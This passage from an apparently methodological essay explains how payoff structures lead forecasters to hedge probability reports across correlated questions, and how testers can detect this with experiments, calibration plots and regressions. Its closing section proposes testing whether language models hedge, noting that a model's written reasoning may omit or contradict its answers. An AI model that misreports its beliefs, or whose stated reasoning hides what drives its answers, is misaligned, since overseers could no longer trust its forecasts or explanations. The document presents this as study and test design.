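| Control | 43 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Payments ten times as large | 43 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
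| Hypothetical payments | 48 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Bonus of half the maximum payment | 41 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Bonus of twice the maximum payment | 44 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Winning bets pay back double | 41 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Winning bets pay back four times the stake | 41 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When payments were ten times as large, an increase of ten percentage points in the true probability raised the average report by only about three.

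The bets also changed the forecasts. People tended to bet heavily on likely events while giving them lower probabilities than the control group did, and those who bet more on an event misreported it more. The theory predicts that anyone who bets part of their money will report the probability implied by the odds, which is 0.5 for the smaller return and 0.25 for the larger. Reports shifted in the predicted direction and were flatter than in the control group, but they were far from constant, and the larger-return group's crossing point was 0.40 instead of 0.25.

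Risk aversion doesn't explain all the shading. Armantier and Treich described events with the same true probabilities in three ways. The slope in the control group was 0.74 for a number between two limits, about 0.56 when a coin toss chose between two such ranges, and about 0.49 for the sum of two dice. The payments were the same each time, so the harder questions made people more cautious for some other reason, such as difficulty with the arithmetic or a dislike of ambiguity. A tester who compares an easy question asked alone with a hard one in a bundle could mistake the effect of difficulty for hedging.

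### An experiment with two forecasts

Both studies pair a forecast with a move in a game, a bonus or a bet. Neither study paid participants based on the sum of their scores for forecasts of two correlated events. Danz and colleagues' urn experiment paid for at most one guess per round, which removes the usual reason to hedge. These experiments make hedging across questions plausible but don't measure it.

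A direct experiment could use a box of 100 tickets, each showing whether a party wins the northern state and whether it wins the southern one. The forecaster knows how many tickets of each kind are in the box.

| Party wins | Positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both states | 48 | 32 |
| North only | 32 | 48 |
| South only | 2 | 18 |
| Neither | 18 | 2 |

In both boxes, the party has a 0.8 chance in the north and a 0.5 chance in the south. To give the forecaster a strong reason to hedge, the experimenter enters ten forecasts of 0.8 for the north on her behalf and asks her only about the south. She can't then reduce her risk by changing the northern forecasts.

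The experimenter can also choose her payoff function. There is one prize, and her chance of winning it depends on her total quadratic score T, which includes the ten northern forecasts. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, she should simply maximise that chance. For a linear payoff, the experimenter sets it to (T − 3.6)/7, where 3.6 is the lowest total she can reach. For a concave payoff, it is 1 − exp(−2(T − 3.6)), and for a convex one it is proportional to exp(T − 3.6) − 1. The tilted-probability formula predicts these answers for the south:

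| Payoff | South alone | Bundle, positive correlation | Bundle, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Concave | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Convex | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The predicted differences in answers are large, but the incentive to hedge is small. With the concave payoff and positive correlation, changing the southern answer from 0.50 to 0.24 raises her chance of the prize by only about 0.9 percentage points. People who still answer 0.5 may simply not have noticed the hedge or not have thought it worth the trouble. Armantier and Treich also note doubts about whether paying people in lottery tickets controls for their attitudes to risk. The experimenter should therefore first check that people respond to the concave payoff on a single question whose answer isn't 0.5.

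### Changing one thing at a time

The same comparisons work with real questions. The simplest is to ask one group about the south alone and another about both the south and the north. Separate groups are safer because someone who answers both versions may remember her first answer and repeat it. The tester must also pay for the lone question separately from any winnings on related questions.

A forecaster may answer differently in the bundle for reasons other than hedging. The northern question might remind her of a relevant poll, or she might anchor on the number she has just given. To account for these effects, the tester runs both versions again with a linear payoff, which makes honesty optimal, and subtracts the resulting change from the change under the concave payoff. If the southern answer falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in the bundle under the concave payoff, and from 0.50 to 0.47 under the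 linear payoff, the estimated hedge is 0.07.

The tester can also check for hedging by reversing the correlation between the southern result and the forecaster's other scores, either by using the second box of tickets or by pairing the south with different questions. Rewording the question to ask whether the party will lose the south doesn't reverse the correlation, because a forecaster who gives the party a 0.24 chance of winning there as a hedge should also give it a 0.76 chance of losing. The reworded question is still useful for testing whether she tends to favour the answer "yes".

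| Cause of the misreport | From alone to bundle | From linear to concave payoff | Reversing the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | No consistent change | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Underconfidence | No change | No change | No change |
| Own-question distortion | Little change | Moves towards 0.5 | No change |
| Information or anchoring from other questions | Changes | No change | May reverse |
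| Cross-question hedge | Changes | Moves as the formula predicts | Reverses |

Overconfidence caused by group normalisation also shows up when a model answers a question alone, so it isn't evidence of a cross-question hedge.

An experimenter can use known probabilities to estimate the own-question distortion first. Armantier and Treich discuss a method from Offerman and others, in which the experimenter fits a curve to a person's reports of known probabilities and uses it to infer her beliefs from her other reports. They note that the curve depends on how hard the known probabilities are to calculate, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to people with stakes or hedging opportunities. The second limitation is useful for testing whether someone is hedging. If the curve from single questions doesn't fit the same person's answers in a bundle of equally difficult questions, something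 about the bundle is affecting her answers.

Unpaid answers are another possible benchmark. With hypothetical payments, the slope in Ouagadougou was 0.90, closer to honesty than in any paid group. But these participants put consecutive simple events in the wrong order an average of 1.7 times, against 1.1 in the control group, so a tester who relies on unpaid answers needs more of them.

### Why hedged answers can be coherent

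Another test is to look for contradictions. The tester asks the same question twice, asks for the chances of winning and of losing, or asks about two events separately and then together. Honest answers should follow the rules of probability, so a contradiction might seem to reveal a hedge.

But a forecaster who hedges perfectly makes no such errors within a bundle. The tilted-probability formula reweights each combination of outcomes by how much a point is worth to her if that combination occurs, and these weights are the same for every question that counts towards the total. Her reports therefore all come from one probability distribution, which differs from the one she believes.

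Suppose the risk-averse forecaster in the two-state example, with payoff −exp(−2T), also has to give the chance that the party wins both states. Her honest answers would be 0.80 for the north, 0.50 for the south and 0.48 for both. Her best reports are about 0.69, 0.49 and 0.45. These reports are consistent with each other and imply a chance of about 0.72 that the party wins at least one state. If the tester repeated a question within the bundle, she would give the same answer both times.

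Contradictions within a bundle are therefore better evidence of error than of hedging. Repeated questions still show how much a forecaster's answers vary for no reason, and a tester can compare any suspected hedge with that variation.

Contradictions between bundles are more informative. Suppose the tester asks for the chance of winning the south in a bundle with the ten fixed northern forecasts, and asks for the chance of losing the south as a standalone question. Under the concave payoff, the forecaster answers 0.24 to the first question and 0.50 to the second. These should add up to 1 but add up to 0.74. Her answers can also contradict each other within a bundle if she commits to early ones before she knows which questions will follow, since she can adjust only the later ones.

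### What a calibration plot hides

A calibration plot groups forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the events in each group happened.

Suppose she has given 200 forecasts of 0.6, all of them hedges. On half, she believed 0.7 but shaded down because a yes would tend to come when her other scores were high. On the other half, she believed 0.5 but shaded up because a yes would tend to come when her other scores were low. If her beliefs are accurate, about 70 events in the first half happen and 50 in the second. That is about 120 out of 200, or 60%, so the plot shows perfect calibration even though every forecast is wrong by ten percentage points. Her average quadratic score is 0.01 lower than honest answers would have earned.

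The shading doesn't always cancel out. In the earlier example of 100 correlated questions, every report was 15 percentage points too low. With enough data, a plot would show that gap but not its cause.

To find the hedge, the tester should split the forecasts according to how each answer moves with the rest of the total. With quadratic scores, the covariance between the answer to question k and her score on all the other questions is

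H_k = Σ_j (2r_j − 1) Cov(Y_j, Y_k)

where the sum leaves out question k. In the example of 200 forecasts, H is positive for the first half and negative for the second. Separate plots would show 70% of events happening in one group and 50% in the other.

The mean–variance formula for her best reports turns this into a regression. If her beliefs are right on average, the expected gap between outcome and report is

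E[Y_k − r_k] ≈ a × H_k + a × (2r_k − 1) × r_k(1 − r_k)

where a is her risk aversion. The first term is the cross-question hedge and the second is the own-question distortion. The tester estimates a separate coefficient for each. A positive coefficient on H_k points to insurance and a negative one to risk-seeking. Underconfidence mostly affects the coefficient on the second term, because it also pulls reports towards 0.5. If both distortions come from a single payoff function, the two coefficients should be about equal.

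For Metaculus's peer scores, the tester replaces 2r_j − 1 with 100 times the question's weight times the difference between the forecaster's log-odds and the field's average log-odds. Since Metaculus squares the total, a forecaster who cares only about the prize money should have a negative coefficient on H_k.

The hard part is getting the covariances, because each question resolves only once. The tester has to estimate them from past elections or a simulation, or ask the forecaster how her southern forecast would change if she knew the northern result. Her answer is better in principle, because she hedges against the correlations she believes in. The tester should fix the covariances before the questions resolve, so that the outcomes can't influence them.

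A single election can also make an honest forecaster look as if she is hedging. Suppose she expects a party to win 50 related races, and it does better than she expected in almost all of them. H_k is positive for all 50 races, and the outcomes are higher than her forecasts, just as they would be if she had lowered her forecasts to insure herself. An honest mistake about the national mood has the same effect. Only more elections or an experiment can separate these explanations.

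### Asking which outcome makes the prize worth more

When a tester can't change the questions or the payoff, a follow-up choice can help. Tsakas observes that Democrats and Republicans often report very different chances for the same political event. They may really disagree, or they may have similar beliefs and exaggerate in favour of their own side.

His coin-flip test, which asks a forecaster to choose between receiving a prize and a helpful campaign donation together or separately, was designed for people who care about the event itself. The same reasoning extends to forecasters whose stake comes from their other forecasts. Let D₁ be the average value of another prize to her if the event happens and D₀ its value if it doesn't. If the donation raises the chance of the event by d, the gain from receiving the prize and the donation together instead of separately is proportional to

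d × (D₁ − D₀)

She prefers them together if the prize is worth more when the event happens, which is also when she overstates its probability.

When the organiser runs a separate lottery for each question, the two-state forecaster reports 0.317 for the south although she believes 0.5. Another prize is worth about 2.1 times as much to her if the party loses the south as if it wins there, because she is then more likely to have missed the northern prize too. She would choose to receive the prize and the donation separately, which correctly shows that her report is too low.

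The extension works only if the donation changes the chance of a southern win without changing what that win would imply about the north. A donation to the national campaign would fail this condition. The test also doesn't show whether her stake comes from the other questions or from her politics, so the tester would need to repeat the test without the northern questions.

### How much a hundred questions are worth

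Correlated questions carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose m scores all have the same variance, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the variance of one score multiplied by [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. Independent scores would give the same precision if there were only

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the effective number of questions.

| Questions | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
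|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 questions to 1,000 adds almost nothing.

The ρ in this formula is the correlation between scores, which can differ from the correlation between events. When two events tend to happen together, a forecaster's scores on them rise and fall together if she gives both a high probability, but move in opposite directions if she gives one a high probability and the other a low one. In a comparison of two forecasters, ρ is the correlation between the differences in their scores.

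The same formula applies to the frequencies in a calibration plot, with ρ as the correlation between outcomes. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.6 on 100 questions for which she correctly believes the probability is 0.7. If the questions are independent, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.046, so the gap of 0.1 is just over twice the standard error. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.15 and the gap could easily be due to chance. The tester would need about 11 separate elections, with 100 questions each, to match the precision of 100 independent questions.

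Correlations between real questions are rarely equal, so the usual remedy is to resample whole events. *AlphaBet* does this for its results on 230 test events, most of which the agent forecast on several dates. To calculate a 95% interval, a program draws 230 events at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the forecasts for each event together. It averages their scores, repeats this many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Drawing individual forecasts instead would treat five forecasts of one event as five separate pieces of evidence and usually make the interval too narrow.

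What counts as one event depends on the source of the correlation. If a national mood links 50 state races, the program should resample whole elections rather than individual states. With only one election, every resample is the same, so the method can't give a useful interval.

Experiments that compare reports avoid this problem because they don't need outcomes. In the two-state example, the hedge lowers the southern report from 0.5 to 0.465. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.15, an experimenter needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing positive with negative correlation doubles the difference to 0.07, so about 72 people per group are enough. The groups of 30 in Blanco and colleagues' first game would have been too small for either comparison.

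### Testing a language model

A language model is in some ways easier to test than a person. A tester can ask it the same question hundreds of times, each in a fresh conversation, and its earlier answers won't carry over unless the software saves them. The tester can also put ten fixed forecasts into the prompt and change only the correlation or the stated payoff.

*AlphaBet*, Turtel and colleagues, and Bereket and Leskovec measured accuracy and calibration. None compared a model's answers to the same question asked alone and in a bundle of correlated questions under different payoff functions, so their results don't show whether language models hedge across questions. The closest comparison is between *AlphaBet* agents with and without a notebook, but the notes also contain evidence from earlier dates, so a difference in forecasts could come from better information.

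A direct test would start with invented events, such as the box of tickets, because the model can't have read about their outcomes. Each box should appear in four kinds of prompt: the southern forecast alone, with ten unrelated forecasts, with ten northern forecasts when the correlation is positive, and with ten northern forecasts when it is negative. The unrelated forecasts show whether a longer prompt changes the answer by itself. The tester should also vary the names, order and probabilities, because a hundred samples from one prompt precisely measure only the response to that prompt. If the difference between answers given with other forecasts and answers given alone has a standard deviation of 0.08 across boxes, about 40 boxes are enough to detect a hedge of 0.035 with 80% probability.

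A tester can learn different things from three versions of the prompt. One that mentions no payoff shows what the model does by default. One that asks the model to maximise its expected total score shows whether it can answer honestly when told to. One that states a concave payoff shows whether it can find a hedge when hedging serves the stated goal. A model that hedges only under the third prompt may just be doing what the user asked. If it also hedges under the first two, its training is a more likely cause, and the tester should look for a nonlinear step in the training reward.

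The model's written reasoning may help, but it can't replace these comparisons. In the coordination game, four people described the hedge but didn't make it, and two others hedged without saying so. Turtel and colleagues' overconfident model sometimes gave a probability of 1 even though it wrote in its reasoning that it might have missed something. If a model's answers follow the predicted pattern when the payoff and the correlation change, that is evidence of hedging even if the written reasoning contains no mention of it.
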